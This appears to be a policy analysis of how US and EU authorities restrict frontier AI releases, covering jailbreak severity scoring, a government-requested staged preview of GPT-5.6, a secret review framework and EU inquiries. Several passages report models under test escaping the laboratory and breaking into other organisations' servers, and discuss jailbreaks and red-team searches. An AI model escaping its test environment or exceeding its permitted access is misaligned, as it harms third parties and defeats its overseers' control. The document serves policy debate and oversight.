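The proposal doesn't yet explain how to combine the scores, an important omission. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. A well-known trick that makes Larch explain things found in any textbook might score 0, 3, 3 and 3. A difficult, secret method that makes it write attacks on power stations might score 3, 2, 1 and 1. Adding gives the trick 9 and the secret method 7, so the company would fix the harmless trick first. Multiplying gives them 0 and 6. Multiplication reflects the danger better, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is harmless however easy it is to use.

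Scoring jailbreaks has other problems. Capability gain depends on what else is available, so if one company releases a poorly protected model, everyone else's jailbreaks immediately look less serious. Discoverability can go from low to high in an hour once somebody posts the method. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks has a reason to score them low, so an outside body such as CAISI would be a better judge.

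Still, an agreed scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about in June. Anthropic has said that it will immediately begin countermeasures for the most severe class, and that it is forming a team to watch for reports around the clock.

### The preview of GPT-5.6

In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the government intervened before the launch. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

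OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, in practice, OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback. The preview started with roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not publicly name, and the company expected to add more the following week.

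In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a general release. In the same announcement, OpenAI also presented the phased release as its own precaution, given how much more capable the model was and how hard it is to test every use. Altman's post that day called the preview "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. His post suggests that there would have been no preview without the request, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the phased release as its own precaution.

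OpenAI sensibly wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest customers could still do their work, since the safeguards might block or delay some legitimate requests. It also planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers, in addition to an automated search for universal jailbreaks that had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

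The administration approved a wide release on 8 July, and Quartz (2026) reports that the public began to get Sol the next day, 13 days after the preview started. The approval shows that officials were satisfied, but it doesn't show what they or the customers had found. A preview with 20 customers is too small to reveal much about rare problems. Even if none of the 20 met a fault that depends on how a customer's systems are set up, that fault could still have affected up to about 14% of customers.

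OpenAI judged in June that Sol fell short of the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and later evidence supports that judgement, since Sol never broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The government could not have known that in June, and asking for two weeks of caution was much less disruptive than withdrawing a product people already relied on.

### A framework the public can't read

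The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline and discussed it with companies on 4 August. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model is one with closed weights, state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two. During the 30-day review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

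Limiting employees' access makes theft harder and reduces the danger from a misbehaving agent inside the company. But Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview only when staff were using it for real work. A developer that postponed such use for a month would learn less about how its model behaves, unless government testers gave the model equally varied tasks.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because the framework then covers releases that developers can reverse but not those they can't. The gap in coverage is smaller for now because the strongest models are closed, but open models are only some months behind.

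A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that attendees had not been allowed to copy or photograph the document and were relying on memory. They still didn't know who would review the models. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

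This secrecy makes it hard to trace how the government has applied the framework since. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) covers the phased release, on 3 September, of OpenAI's first model with a Critical rating. Outsiders can't tell from such a release whether officials reviewed the model for a month beforehand or never saw it.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently didn't prevent all such sharing, because OpenAI let the British institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's launch in November.

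### What European law asks for

European law lets developers choose who gets access first but can penalise them for handling the risks badly. The EU's code of practice lists staged access among the safeguards developers must consider.

| | American framework | Order against Fable 5 | European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the first users | The developer, with the government | The government, by nationality | The developer |
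| Can the public read the criteria? | No | No | Yes |
| When it applies | Before release | After release | Mainly after release; earlier stages are in dispute |
| Penalty for refusing | None in the order | Export control penalties | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It first used these powers in response to incidents in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed that the office had sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

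Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore doubt that it covers these incidents, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). But the people who told Bloomberg about the inquiry think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

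Both readings are plausible. The companies intended these tests to stay in the laboratory, which favours the exemption. But the models ended up on real companies' servers, and an exemption for laboratory work makes little sense once the work has left the laboratory. The defence would also be weaker for any model that was already on sale during the test.

The answer affects more than these two companies. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the Commission could fine a developer for mishandling a launch to a thousand customers but not for a test that led to a breach of Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc, the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

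### Whether officials should choose the first users

One argument for state control is that governments know things developers don't. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile state is looking for a particular kind of hacking tool, or that a power company hasn't fixed a flaw that a new model could find. It can also compare unreleased models from several companies, which none of those companies can do.

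The Fable 5 case does little to support this argument. The only known basis for the order was a report by Amazon's researchers, which Anthropic could evaluate at least as well as the NSA could. Officials may have had other information, but they disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order rested on sound secret information or was a mistake.

The stronger argument is that companies in a race shouldn't be the only judges of when to stop. Bove notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to list their shares, and delaying a model costs either company money. A reviewer with no stake in the launch can ask for two more weeks of testing. Even Anthropic, while protesting the order, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, one of the fiercest critics, concedes in *The Trump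 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the executive may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Critics worry most that governments will choose who gets access for political reasons. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic counterpart. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

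There is no public evidence that either has happened. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had an easier relationship with the administration, so June's events don't look like a simple vendetta against Anthropic. But the suspicion is hard to dispel because the terms were settled privately. Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Those conditions are reasonable, but nobody outside the talks can say whether they were the only ones.

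Calling a government request "voluntary" doesn't give companies much protection. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing its rival lose two products in one evening. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime. Formal licensing would at least give a company a decision to challenge in court, whereas a judge has hardly anything to review when a company accepts a request.

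Restrictions also delay defenders. Anthropic's security partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although they could still use the company's other models. Anthropic had estimated on 2 June that its rivals would have comparable models in six to 12 months. Two weeks is 4% to 8% of that head start, a tolerable loss if it stops a serious threat but a large one for a minor jailbreak. Foreign partners waited longer, even though a hospital in Germany may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio.

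Some secrecy about standards is justified, because a published hacking test would let developers train their models to do badly on it and would show adversaries what the government can detect. But a company also needs to know what could get its product withdrawn. The Atlantic Council proposes what seems a fair division, keeping technical details secret and publishing the rest, including which abilities trigger a review, how serious a jailbreak must be, how much notice the developer gets and how it can appeal.

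Its proposals for emergencies are more mixed. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to write a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 48-hour rule would have helped in June, because somebody outside the executive would have seen the evidence, but the expiry date would have made no difference, since the government lifted the controls after 18 days. Requiring ongoing harm is too strict. If a jailbreak let anyone attack power stations, officials should be able to act before the first station failed. A written finding of serious and imminent danger would be a better test.

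The Atlantic Council also sees a risk that companies will stop telling the government about problems if their reports can trigger a ban. Outside researchers might do the same. Amazon's report led to a partner's best model being taken offline for nearly three weeks, so the next team to find a bypass may hesitate to report it, and a competitor may be tempted to exaggerate one. Officials could reduce both dangers by independently confirming a finding before they act and, while they check, ordering the developer to switch off only the affected function.
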